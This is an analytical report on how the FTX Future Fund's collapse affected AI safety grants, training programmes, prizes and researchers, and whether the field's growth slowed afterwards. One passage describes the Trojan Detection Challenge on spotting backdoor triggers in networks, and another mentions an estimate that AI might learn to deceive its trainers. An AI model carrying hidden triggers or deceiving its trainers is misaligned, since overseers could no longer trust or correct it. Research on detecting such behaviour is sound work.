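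Both papers acknowledge financial support from FTX's funders, so at least some of the regrant had probably arrived. Microsoft, Encultured AI and AI Journal also contributed. BERI later returned all its FTX funds to the estate. If these included the BASALT regrant, BERI had to find other money to repay it after the competition ended.

Open Philanthropy also gave BERI $70,000 for BASALT at some point. The 2022 competition had a previous edition and several other backers, so it would almost certainly have gone ahead without the Future Fund. At most, the regrant accelerated it, probably by paying for larger prizes and more judging.

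### The Trojan Detection Challenge and Gabriel Recchia's study

The Trojan Detection Challenge dealt with neural networks that behave normally until their input contains a hidden trigger. For example, someone who tampers with a network's training could make it misread any road sign with a particular sticker on it. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the sticker, so participants had to look for signs of tampering in the network itself. This made the challenge an evaluation project and, in part, an interpretability project.

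The Future Fund's $50,000 was for competition prizes at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in late 2022. The organisers held another edition in 2023, this time on large language models, so the series did not depend on the Future Fund to continue. It is unclear whether the first edition would have taken place without the prize money, or who paid the 2022 winners.

Recchia's project would be a better test of dependence on funding than any of the contests, because it was a long research project and was probably still at an early stage when the money stopped. Recchia, then at the University of Cambridge, planned to train language models to find flaws in other models' arguments, and then to test whether these criticisms helped non-experts judge the arguments correctly. If they did, people might be able to supervise AI systems on subjects they did not fully understand.

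Recchia also entered the Inverse Scaling Prize and won a third prize for a task about rounding numbers. Some larger models rounded to two decimal places instead of two significant figures, turning 93,786.33378597 into 93,786.33 rather than 94,000. The Future Fund had therefore chosen to support his work twice, through an open-call grant and a prize contest it was financing.

He stayed in the field. In 2025 he and several colleagues published *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of long answers in which experts marked the errors, for testing how well models and people detect mistakes. This is close to the subject of his FTX grant, so the loss evidently did not end his interest in it. But the paper appeared more than two years after the collapse, which could reflect either a long delay or normal progress.

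We can't classify Recchia's grant without knowing how much of the $380,000 he had received by November 2022, whether another funder replaced the rest, and how the project changed. If he had already received enough to cover most of the work, the collapse would have barely affected it. If he had received little and found no other funder, the later paper would be good evidence that he could continue with less money. We know that the line of research survived, but not how much it depended on the grant.

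### Interpretability

Evan Murphy's $30,000 grant is one of the few from the Future Fund that clearly supported interpretability, and it equals about 0.1% of the fund's estimated AI safety awards. The total rises to $180,000, or about 0.6%, if it includes the Trojan Detection Challenge and the $100,000 student competition on eliciting latent knowledge, which are both only partly about interpretability. Some unpublished grants may also have supported this research, but nothing suggests that the fund was a major source of money for it.

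Much of the best-known interpretability work took place inside AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, which paid for it from their own budgets. FTX probably paid for more interpretability research through its investment in Anthropic than through all its grants, and Anthropic kept that money when FTX failed.

The independent organisations also relied mainly on other sources of funding. Open Philanthropy was the main funder of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studied how language models carry out specific tasks internally. Redwood is not among the 112 entries in the Future Fund's July lists. Bankman-Fried was one of several investors in Conjecture, a London start-up that worked on interpretability in 2022. Conjecture, like Anthropic, could probably keep what it had received. FAR AI's only clearly documented FTX money was the regrant for the Inverse Scaling Prize, which was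 not an interpretability project.

The collapse is a weak test of how much interpretability depended on philanthropic funding. If the Future Fund had supplied 1% of the money for interpretability and nobody replaced any of it, the field would have been about 1% smaller, and one company could have hidden the loss completely by hiring a few more researchers. Interpretability grew a great deal after 2022, but that growth doesn't show whether it needed philanthropy, because its main funders were still paying.

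A large funding cut by Open Philanthropy or one of the AI companies would be a much better test of how much these projects depend on funding than the FTX collapse was. Open Philanthropy's higher funding bar may have had a similar but small effect, but it was not specific to interpretability.

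## What happened to academics, training programmes, prizes and independent researchers

The collapse did the clearest damage to training programmes. Of four that the Future Fund had supported, one closed in 2023, one did not run again that year, one carried on with unpaid organisers, and one survived. Ought, which had received the largest AI regrant, turned its main project into a company. Open Philanthropy rescued a prize contest about the future of AI. It is unclear what happened to the big university grants, but at least one doctoral student had to leave Cambridge because his money never arrived.

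| Grant | Channel | Known replacement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought, $5 million | Regrant | $358,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, then $9 million from investors | Elicit became a company in 2023 |
| Lionel Levine, $1.5 million | Open call | None identified | Unclear |
| Anca Dragan, $800,000 | Open call | None identified | Unclear |
| Sergey Levine, $600,000 | Open call | None identified | Unclear |
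| ML Safety Scholars, up to $490,000 | Regrant | None identified | Ran in 2022 but not in 2023 |
| AI Safety Camp, $290,000 | Open call | Open Philanthropy refused | Continued with much less money |
| AI Safety Support, $200,000 | Open call | None in time | Closed in July 2023 |
| Apart Research, $95,000 | Regrant | $59,000 in 2024 | Survived, but later came close to shutting down |
| Four independent researchers, $158,600 in all | Regrants | None identified | At least two stayed in AI safety |
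| AI Worldview Prize, up to $1.5 million per entry | Run by the fund itself | $225,000 from Open Philanthropy | New contest in 2023 |

Without the prize, these grants add up to about $9.1 million, more than a quarter of the Future Fund's estimated AI safety awards.

### Ought and Elicit

Elicit, Ought's research assistant, finds papers and extracts information from them. The Future Fund counted it as safety work because Ought wanted people to be able to supervise the steps an AI system takes, not only its final answer.

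The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $358,000 in early 2023 was about 7% of the FTX regrant. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a company with both a social and a commercial purpose, and had transferred most of its staff there. Three directors with no interest in the new company made the decision using an independent valuation, and Ought received a stake in the company. Elicit raised $9 million from investors, nearly twice the FTX regrant, and reported more than 200,000 users a month.

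Ought said it made the change because a company could raise money and grow. Losing FTX's funding may have made this more urgent, but Ought might have moved a popular product out of the nonprofit anyway. It is also unclear how much of the $5 million Ought had received by November 2022.

Elicit could turn to investors because it had a product they could hope to profit from. Most AI safety projects have nothing to sell, so Elicit's survival is weak evidence of how they would cope with losing funding. It also doesn't show how much of Ought's safety research continued, since investors were paying for the research assistant. Ought itself kept operating on a modest scale, with revenue of $2.16 million and expenses of $2.41 million in 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Ought Inc*.

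### University researchers

Korbinian Kettnaker began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, counting on a $158,000 Future Fund grant. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, reported for Reuters that the money had not arrived by November. Kettnaker had expected it in time for his first end-of-term bill, and did not realise at first that the news about FTX would affect him.

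His fees were about £27,000 a year and his stipend was £18,000, so the grant would have covered nearly three years of a four-year course. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He found none, asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February. Howcroft's article appeared two months later, too soon to show whether he returned.

Kettnaker's grant may not count as AI safety, but his case is the clearest example of work that stopped because FTX money did not arrive. Open Philanthropy's emergency programme was already open in November, but not everyone found help. Howcroft does not report whether Kettnaker applied to it.

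The professors with the largest AI grants were safer because they already had university posts. Their grants were more likely to pay for students, assistants and equipment than to keep the professors employed. If Lionel Levine's money stopped, for example, he would keep his job at Cornell but might not be able to hire a student as planned.

This makes it hard to tell whether a university grant mattered by checking whether the professor is still publishing. A mathematician who loses an alignment grant can return to other mathematics without a visible break in his career. Lionel Levine's grant seems the most likely of the university grants to have led to new work, since the fund's staff said they might not otherwise have considered his project. Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine worked on subjects closer to mainstream machine learning, so they probably had more potential funders. But without knowing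 how much each grant had paid out by November, we can't classify any of the three grants with much confidence.

Smaller university grants could also run for years. The fund had awarded $100,000 over three years for research assistants to help Claudia Shi, a PhD student working on AI safety at Columbia. If the fund was paying in instalments, most of the money would still have been due when FTX failed.

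Other academics had received money they might have to return. In February 2023 FTX asked people who had received payments from the bankrupt companies to send the money back by the end of the month, though it did not mention the Future Fund by name. One American grantee who had received more than $150,000 told Howcroft they were trying to return it. Mark Felger, a lawyer, had heard from about a dozen people in Europe and the United States who had received between $100,000 and $2 million each. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait.

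A university can sometimes handle such a demand for a researcher. The University of Toronto was preparing to comply with one over a grant for a platform that collects academics' forecasts, according to The Logic, while two other Canadian universities would not say what they planned to do. These were not AI grants. Cornell, Princeton, Brown and Cambridge did not respond to Reuters, so it is unclear whether they used their own funds to replace any money their researchers lost.

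### AI Safety Support

AI Safety Support coached newcomers, ran a newsletter and provided a legal home for small projects. By July 2022 it had received $200,000 from the Future Fund, $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $25,000 from EA Funds, the parent of the Long-Term Future Fund, according to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*. The Future Fund provided 47% of this money.

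AI Safety Support closed in July 2023. In *Shutting Down AI Safety Support*, its head described the closure as an indefinite pause and gave burnout and lack of money as reasons. The organisation had run out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide on its application. A commenter thought lack of funding was the whole reason, but the head was not looking for new offers and would not have wanted to be in charge the next time the organisation needed to raise money.

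Poor information made the shortage worse. A few weeks earlier, the head had spoken to a donor who could have funded the organisation for a whole year. The donor hesitated because the Long-Term Future Fund had not yet approved the organisation's application, and assumed the fund had concerns about it. The fund was actually short of money, but the head learned this only a few days after announcing the closure.

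The collapse probably contributed to this by removing a donor that had provided nearly half of AI Safety Support's known funding, and by leaving more applicants competing for the Long-Term Future Fund's money. But the Long-Term Future Fund was also short of money because it was becoming more independent of Open Philanthropy, and the head's burnout might have ended the work anyway.

AI Safety Support closed, but the charity behind it continued to host other projects, and its head moved to a new organisation, Ashgro. Another group, AI Safety Quest, took over some of the work of helping newcomers.

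### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, which runs team research projects for newcomers, had already received much of its FTX money when the exchange failed, but set aside $255,000 in case the estate asked for it back. That equalled about 88% of the $290,000 the Future Fund had listed for the camp.

In early 2023 AI Safety Camp asked Open Philanthropy to cover its FTX money. Open Philanthropy refused, and also turned down at least one other organisation that was bringing people into the field, one of the organisers said in a comment on *Funding case AI Safety Camp*. In June the camp froze a year's salary for three staff. Its operations coordinator had to leave, and the two remaining organisers ran the ninth edition as volunteers.

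The ninth edition, held after the collapse, nevertheless had about 150 participants. The first eight had 251 in total, or about 31 each, so participation was roughly five times the earlier average. The camp was able to host more people by working online and letting project leaders choose their own teams, but it also relied on two people working unpaid, which the participant numbers don't show.

The organisers' budgets for the tenth edition show what they had to give up:

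| | Normal edition | Budget edition |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | 3 people for 6 months | 2 people for 4 months |
| Organisers' pay | $126,000 | $56,000 |
| Stipends for participants | $185,000 | None |
| Total, including software | $313,000 | $58,000 |

The organisers raised just enough for a budget edition, at less than a fifth of the normal cost. This left them no time to support teams once projects had started. Without stipends, participants who had no savings would also find it harder to take part.

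The camp also had weak prospects with other funders. An evaluator who had assessed it for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund was not very interested in most of its projects. The organisers thought it was a poor fit for Open Philanthropy because it had no university affiliation and did not select heavily for promising young people. One of them also suspected that his public criticism of Open Philanthropy had hurt its chances. If the remaining funders judged the camp correctly, the cuts may have moved money to better projects. But without FTX, the camp had hardly anyone else to ask if those funders were wrong.

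The effects of such a cut can take years to appear. When the organisers checked, six of the camp's alumni were working at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, including both of its co-founders. One of the six credited the camp with getting him into the field, and thought no other formal programme could have done so. If a smaller camp recruits fewer people like him, we would have no way to identify the missing researchers.

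### ML Safety Scholars and Apart Research

ML Safety Scholars taught machine learning and AI safety, mostly to undergraduates, in the summer of 2022. More than 450 people applied and just over 100 got places. Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reported that 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. The programme ended before FTX failed, so the collapse could affect only later editions.

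Students received $4,500 for nine weeks, so stipends for 100 students would come to $450,000 of the $490,000 that the Future Fund had offered. Woodside surveyed all 63 graduates, who had to respond to receive their final payment, and most said they would not have done the programme without the stipend. He estimated that more than 30 graduates were motivated students who could not otherwise have taken part.

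The students' survey answers are some of the best evidence that FTX money had an effect, because they come from the people who would have had to do without it. But the students were describing a choice they never had to make, and the survey left out everyone who dropped out. Some students might also have found another way to study the material, since most of it was online.

Woodside expected another edition, but the programme did not run in 2023. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised it, continued to offer a shorter course for students who already knew deep learning, and ran it again from June to August 2023. The Center had advertised this course in *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program* in September 2022, before FTX collapsed. It paid much less and took much less time, so it could not fully replace a summer programme for beginners who needed an income.

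The organisers do not seem to have given a reason for dropping the summer programme. The loss of its main funder is an obvious possible explanation, but the centre might also have preferred the shorter course, which avoided some of the problems Woodside described, including 19 suspected cases of plagiarism and a workload for him of about 30 hours a week.

Of the four, Apart Research most clearly survived. The Future Fund awarded it $95,000 to create an organisation that would share research ideas and bring new people into AI safety. It later received $59,000 through ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander. Longterm Wiki dates that grant to February 2024.

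Apart later came close to closing. *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* describes a campaign to raise $954,800 in 21 days, enough to cover eight full-time staff and other costs for about a year. According to an update on Manifund, Apart's founder afterwards became chairman and interim chief executive, and the organisation carried on.

Apart's yearly budget had grown to about ten times the size of the FTX regrant, so other donors were clearly willing to support it, though they may not have been willing to pay to start it. Its later funding crisis is weak evidence about FTX, because an organisation of eight people could have run short of money at many points in the intervening years.

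### The AI Worldview Prize

On 23 September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered large prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. Its staff thought that too few people had scrutinised the beliefs behind their grants and that correcting a mistake could save them from wasting hundreds of millions of dollars.

The contest was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the fund defined roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that transformed the economy to a similar extent. The staff published their own probabilities and offered $500,000 for an argument that moved one of them far enough:

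| Claim | The fund's estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

An entry could win $1.5 million if it moved either of the first two estimates below 3% or above 75%. The fund also offered $200,000 prizes for work that became the standard reference on a question or the standard critique of the fund's position. The staff would be judging challenges to their own views, so they planned to let a panel of experienced forecasters award prizes to entries the staff had unfairly rejected.

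Few people were likely to win the largest prizes. The fund guaranteed only three prizes of $50,000 and at least three of $15,000, a total of

3 × $50,000 + 3 × $15,000 = $195,000

although it could give fewer of these if someone won a larger one.

Entries were due on 23 December, six weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Beckstead added a note, in a personal capacity, saying that the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid. Some entrants had already put in a lot of work. One, who had spent a couple of weeks on research and planned to spend five more, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether another funder might step in.

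Within about ten days of the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy (2022) announced that it would hold its own contest in early 2023, with a smaller prize pool and different judges, because it did not want the entrants' work to go to waste. In December it confirmed that anything published since 23 September would be eligible, so people did not have to hold back finished essays. The new deadline was 31 May 2023, more than five months after the original deadline.

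The contest drew 135 submissions. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) named six winners in September, of whom two received $50,000 each, two $37,500 and two $25,000. The prizes totalled $225,000, a figure also given in Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*.

The top prize was only a thirtieth of what the Future Fund had offered, but the total was $30,000 more than it had guaranteed. As with the Inverse Scaling Prize, the winners lost far less from FTX's collapse than the advertised maximum suggests. But that maximum may have attracted outside experts who would not have spent months on an essay for $50,000, and we don't know how many of them stopped when FTX failed.

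Several winners argued that AI was less dangerous than many in the field believed. David Wheaton, for example, estimated a less than 1% chance that AI systems would by default learn to deceive their trainers. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Halperin had asked in November 2022 whether work published since the Future Fund's announcement would count, which suggests he already had an entry in mind. The judges did not endorse all the winners' conclusions.

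FTX's prize probably led to the contest, even though Open Philanthropy paid for it. Open Philanthropy had supported research on these questions for years, but it announced this contest to salvage work that people had begun for the Future Fund. Without FTX's original offer, there might have been no contest. The collapse delayed the contest and made its top prizes smaller.

### Independent researchers

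By June 2022 the Future Fund's regrantors had made more than 30 grants for developing people's skills or helping them change careers, worth between $1,450 and $175,000 each. Four regrants for AI safety research show how short many of them were:

| Researcher | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| David Xu | $50,000 | Six months |
| Andi Peng | $42,600 | Four months, including computing costs |
| Thomas Kwa | $37,500 | Three months |
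| Aaron Scher | $28,500 | A summer in Berkeley |

The fund had approved Kwa's and Peng's grants by mid-June. If they started soon afterwards, Kwa would have finished by mid-September and Peng by mid-October. Scher's summer had also ended before FTX failed. Only Xu's six months were likely to overlap with the collapse.

At least two of the four stayed in the field. Kwa later joined METR, and Scher joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to work on AI governance. Their FTX-funded projects had probably finished by November, so their careers don't show that they could have done those projects without the money. A few months of funding might have helped them get longer-term jobs, or they might have been talented enough to find those jobs anyway.

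For people like them, the main loss was the next grant they might have applied for. The FTX Future Fund intended some regrants as a first step, and part of the regrantors' pay depended on whether the fund later supported projects they had started. When the fund closed, a researcher who had just finished a successful trial period lost the funder most likely to support further work. Open Philanthropy helped some of these people with $753,162 for career transitions, but did not publish their names or what they did next.

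How badly an individual suffered also depended on their savings and other work. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a freelance researcher describes receiving $33,000 to find or train research analysts. When rumours about FTX began, she dropped the project with about 20% of the money unspent. This was easy for her because she was used to balancing several clients and kept savings for quiet periods. Someone she knew had left a job and moved to another country because of an FTX grant, and then had to pay to move back.

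We cannot tell from these accounts what happened to a typical grantee, because nobody seems to have published a survey of the people who lost Future Fund money. One grantee, guessing from the size of online groups, told Howcroft that there were probably hundreds of students with grants of $10,000 to $50,000. This is hard to reconcile with the total of 262 grants and investments of all kinds in the fund's June accounts, although the fund made more grants afterwards and could have paid several students through a single grant.

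### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a whole group by the members who are still visible. It is a serious problem here because people who remain in AI safety publish papers, join known organisations and write about their careers, while people who leave often stop writing about the field.

Suppose 100 researchers lose their grants and half of them leave AI safety. Someone searching online might find 45 of the 50 who stayed but only 15 of the 50 who left. The share who stayed would then appear to be 45 out of 60, or 75%, when it was 50%. Searching harder for the names we already know would reduce this error, but it would still miss people whose names never appeared on a public list.

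Projects that never began are even harder to find. In June 2022 the Future Fund was preparing to recruit founders for projects it wanted to see, and to help create a start-up of its own. We can't trace what happened to those founders after the collapse, because the fund had not publicly named them and some may never have known it would have approached them. We also can't trace the students who might have joined a second summer of ML Safety Scholars.

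Kettnaker's case was reported partly because he had already enrolled when FTX failed and had to leave. If FTX had failed in August instead of November, he might have turned down his place and taken a job. The loss to research would have been about the same, but probably nobody would have written about it.

News coverage can distort the picture in the other direction. Reporters covering the collapse's effect on academics will look for people it harmed, and a student who quickly found another grant makes a less interesting story. Organisations appealing for money also have reasons to emphasise their difficulties. The known closures and survivals alone therefore don't give a reliable failure rate for the fund's grantees.

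### Whether regrants were harder to replace

The AI cases don't support the prediction that regrants would be harder to replace than staff-led grants. Only one staff-led AI grant is on record, so we can compare the regrants only with open-call grants.

The training programmes with regrants did no worse than those with open-call grants. Of the two with regrants, Apart Research survived and ML Safety Scholars did not return. Of the two from the open call, AI Safety Camp shrank and AI Safety Support closed. The contests with regrants also did fairly well. Open Philanthropy paid the winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize and contributed to the MineRL BASALT competition. If anything, these outcomes are the opposite of what we would expect if regrants were harder to replace than open-call grants.

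But these are very few projects, and they differed in ways that probably mattered more than how the fund had found them. A contest that has already received its entries needs a small, fixed sum, while a training programme needs new money every year. Ought could raise money from investors, but AI Safety Camp could not. We also don't know how much the fund still owed most of these grantees in November, so we can't calculate what share of the loss other funders replaced.

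The regrants to individual researchers would be a fairer test because there were many of them, but they are also the least documented. If many of those researchers asked Open Philanthropy for help and were refused, the prediction could be right even though the better-known regrants did well.

Staff-led grants were not always safe either. The Atlas Fellowship, which offered scholarships and a summer programme to talented high-school students, had a $5 million staff-led grant and later shut its programme down. It cited the change in funding as one reason, but its staff had also found the programmes less effective than they had hoped, and some thought they could do more good working in AI safety.

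## Whether the field as a whole slowed down

The available counts show no clear slowdown in AI safety after FTX failed. The number of papers roughly doubled in 2023, and by 2025 there were about as many technical researchers as the earlier trend suggested, or more. Founders started fewer technical organisations in 2023 than in 2022, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. However, these counts could easily miss a temporary setback, especially because the release of ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy brought new people and money into the field.

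### How a before-and-after comparison works

Health researchers often judge a policy by measuring an outcome at regular intervals before and after the policy begins. They extend the pre-policy trend past the start date to serve as the counterfactual, and the gap between that trend and what happened is the estimated effect. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* illustrates this with monthly hospital admissions for acute coronary events before and after a smoking ban.

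For a growing field, a simple version of the model is

ln *N* = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *dD*(*t* − *T*)

where *N* is the number of papers or researchers, *t* is time in years, *T* is November 2022, and *D* is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The earlier growth rate is *b*, any sudden jump or drop is *c*, and any change in the growth rate is *d*. If the collapse caused a temporary dip, *c* would be negative and *d* positive, because the field would fall and then catch up. If it caused a lasting delay, *c* would be negative and *d* about zero.

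A delay can be hard to see because a field that grows 28% a year and loses three months of growth ends up only about 6% below its projected size. We also have only six yearly data points, from 2020 to 2025, to estimate the model's four unknowns, so we can do little more than compare growth rates by eye.

### Papers

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* searched arXiv, a website where AI researchers post their papers, for phrases specific to AI safety and counted each paper once. A separate count covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. For that count, a language model classified every accepted paper from its title and abstract.

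| Year | Safety papers on arXiv | Safety papers at the three conferences | Share of the conferences' papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 351 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 427 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 890 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 744 | 6.1% |

The arXiv count grew by 22% from 2021 to 2022. At that rate there would have been about 520 papers in 2023, but there were 890.

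In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) found a similar pattern in almost 70,000 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers averaged 63 a year in 2021 and 2022, then rose to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Silva also used a language model to classify the papers and checked samples with a second model and by hand.

The field also grew under a much broader definition of safety research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that researchers published about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023. The yearly number grew by 312% over that period, or about 33% a year on average, with an especially big jump in 2023.

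None of these series shows a dip, but a delay is harder to rule out. The conference counts grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, and we can't tell whether that growth would have come sooner if FTX had survived. Some of the arXiv growth may also reflect a change in vocabulary, since a keyword search finds more papers when researchers start describing existing work as AI safety.

Conference counts are a particularly poor guide to evaluation work. Silva found only 11 papers mainly about evaluating dangerous capabilities among 2,182 safety papers. Evaluation organisations often publish in reports or on their own websites, so their work could have slowed or sped up without changing the counts much.

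### Researchers

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimated that the field had about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy. The same author's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work.

In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, the author said that the 2022 model had technical researchers increasing by 28% a year. Starting from 300, that gives

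300 × 1.28³ ≈ 629

in 2025. The 2025 study counted 604, about 4% fewer. But the study itself compared this with a prediction of 484 from the old model, probably because the model's fitted curve was below 300 in 2022. By that comparison, the field was 25% larger than expected. A small shortfall and a large surplus are both consistent with the same data, depending on where we start the projection.

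Neither comparison shows what happened in 2023. The 2025 study's yearly series uses each organisation's 2025 size for every year the organisation existed. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year since 2010. If an organisation had cut its staff from 20 to 10 in early 2023 and later rehired them, the series would show 20 throughout.

The counts are also rough. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made an intuitive guess for each organisation. A commenter pointed out that the estimate for 2016 had risen from fewer than 50 researchers in the old study to more than 100 in the new one. The commenter thought the current number might be 50% to 100% too low if past revisions were a guide. An error that large would hide a delay of a few months.

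A newer count may improve the estimate of the field's present size. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* (2026) describes a project for MATS, a research training programme, in which a researcher tried in spring 2026 to find every AI safety organisation and estimate its headcount and spending. MATS was expected to publish the results later that year. But the count can show a dip in 2023 only if it includes past headcounts.

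### New organisations

The 2025 study also recorded when each organisation began. Sorting one version of its list by founding year, and removing a duplicate entry for Apart Research, gives:

| Founded | Technical | Policy, advocacy and other non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |
| 2025 (to September) | 5 | 2 |

The fall from 14 to 10 technical organisations is the closest thing to a slowdown in any of these series, but it is weak evidence because such small numbers vary a lot by chance. If founders started organisations at random times at a constant average rate of 12 a year, the totals for any two years would differ by at least four nearly half the time.

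Whether ten new organisations in 2023 was fewer than we should have expected depends on the growth rate we compare it with. The list had 39 technical organisations founded by the end of 2022. At the study's estimated long-run growth rate of 24% a year, about nine more would have been founded in 2023. But the list had grown by about 56% in both 2021 and 2022, and at that rate it would have added 22. The 24% estimate comes from a curve fitted to data through 2025, so it already includes any slowdown after FTX collapsed. The 56% rate excludes that period but is based on only two years, which may have been unusually good for starting an organisation.

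The founding dates are debatable. The study dates METR to 2023, when it separated from the Alignment Research Center, while *A Genealogy of AI Safety* dates it to 2022, when the team started. Counting METR in 2022 would make the fall between 2022 and 2023 steeper, from 15 organisations to 9 instead of from 14 to 10.

The list probably also leaves out many of the organisations that the collapse hurt most, because the author compiled it in 2025. AI Safety Support, which closed in 2023, is missing, and so is Ought. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists only three closures in the field's history: the Future Fund itself, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI's Superalignment team. Its count of a record 24 new organisations in 2024 isn't independent confirmation, because it took its new organisations from an analysis of field growth on the Effective Altruism Forum, probably this same study.

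### ChatGPT as a rival explanation

A before-and-after comparison can separate the effects of two events only if they happen far enough apart or affect different groups. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so yearly data can't distinguish the timing of its release from that of the FTX bankruptcy.

ChatGPT drew far more public attention to AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the news sites it sampled published an average of 132 articles about AI a month in the six months before the release and 842 a month afterwards. AI companies also grew quickly. A commenter on the 2025 field study quoted figures showing that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, although most did not work on safety.

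Governments began to fund the field on a large scale in 2023. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records a £100 million (about $125 million) programme for what became the UK AI Security Institute. That is nearly four times the Future Fund's estimated $32 million in AI safety awards, although it was a budget for future work and the government did not offer it to former FTX grantees. In the 2025 study, the institute had 50 technical safety staff, more than a third of such staff at technical organisations founded in 2023. Without this one institute, the field's growth after FTX would look noticeably weaker.

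The counts combine all these changes. If the loss of FTX money had made the field 10% smaller and ChatGPT had made it 30% larger, we would observe

0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17

or 17% growth, and the loss would be invisible.

*Are We in Control?* notes that adding a comparison group can strengthen a before-and-after study. A suitable comparison here would be a field that gained from ChatGPT but had not depended on FTX, such as AI research as a whole. Contaldi (2026) estimated that submissions to arXiv's main AI category grew by about 47% a year from January 2022 to November 2025. Safety papers on arXiv grew by 108% in 2023, so safety did not fall behind the rest of AI.

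AI ethics may be a closer comparison, since it also studies harms from AI and probably received much less FTX money than safety did. Silva found that ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of conference papers from 2020 to 2025, while safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. This makes a large, lasting loss to safety research less likely. But ChatGPT probably attracted more people to safety than to ethics or to AI research in general. If so, safety could have outgrown both fields even if losing FTX's money slowed its growth.

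### How a real setback could stay hidden

FTX and the other specialist funders may never have supported the people who write most safety papers. In the three-conference count, a full-text search of about 2,300 safety papers from 2019 to 2026 confirmed links to known safety organisations and funders in about 600, or 26%, although it probably missed some.

We can use this to estimate how large a dip to expect. If 26% of papers depended on the main philanthropic funders, and nobody replaced the Future Fund's 27% share of their 2022 grants, the number of papers would fall by roughly

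0.26 × 0.27 ≈ 7%

The three conferences would then have accepted about 109 safety papers in 2023 with FTX's money, instead of 101. Either number is about double the earlier 48. The estimate crudely assumes that papers rise and fall in proportion to funding. The share of papers linked to specialist funders was probably higher in 2023 than in later years, but even if it was half, the expected loss would be only about 14%.

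Papers also come out months after the research is funded. Some papers presented in 2023 reported work finished before FTX failed, and a project that ended in December 2022 might otherwise have produced its first paper in 2024. By then, the number of safety papers was growing so fast that a few missing ones would have been hard to notice.

Yearly totals also hide short interruptions. Suppose the collapse stopped a quarter of all AI safety work from mid-November 2022 to mid-February 2023, and that work then resumed as before. That would be a serious disruption for the people involved, but half of the gap would fall in each year, so each year's total would drop by only about 3%.

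Monthly data are of limited help in dating a change in growth. Contaldi looked for changes in the growth of all arXiv submissions, which number tens of thousands a month. When Contaldi allowed for one change after the pandemic, the best estimate of its date was around the turn of 2022–23, with a plausible range from October to February that includes both the FTX bankruptcy and the release of ChatGPT. When Contaldi allowed for two, the first moved to mid-2022, before either event, and could not be separated from the recovery after the pandemic. AI safety produces far fewer papers, so changes in its growth would be even harder to date.

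### Data that could separate the two events

Grant applications respond to events faster than published papers do. Bergal and colleagues reported that monthly applications to the Long-Term Future Fund rose from 69 in 2022 to 90 in early 2023. The FTX collapse and the release of ChatGPT could both explain the rise, since people who had lost FTX money needed a new funder and ChatGPT made more people want to work on AI safety.

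The increase might not even be a break from the earlier trend. Applications had already nearly doubled from 35 a month in late 2021. The three periods are roughly equally spaced, so continued growth at that pace would have produced about

69 × 69/35 ≈ 136

applications a month in early 2023, well above the actual 90. We shouldn't put much weight on a projection from two points, but it shows that a rise after November 2022 is not necessarily an effect of anything that happened that month.

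Monthly figures that distinguished former FTX grantees from newcomers would be much more useful. The collapse left people short of money within days, while ChatGPT's effects on careers, company budgets and government policy took longer. *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (2025), a study of ChatGPT's effect on research abstracts, similarly left out December 2022 because people take time to adopt a new technology. A surge of former FTX grantees in late November and December would therefore point to the collapse, and a later surge of newcomers would point to ChatGPT.

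Monthly hiring records could show whether the loss of money affected the amount of work. The release of ChatGPT should have affected all of the Future Fund's grantees, so if hiring between December 2022 and February 2023 fell only at those still owed money, the collapse would be the more likely cause.

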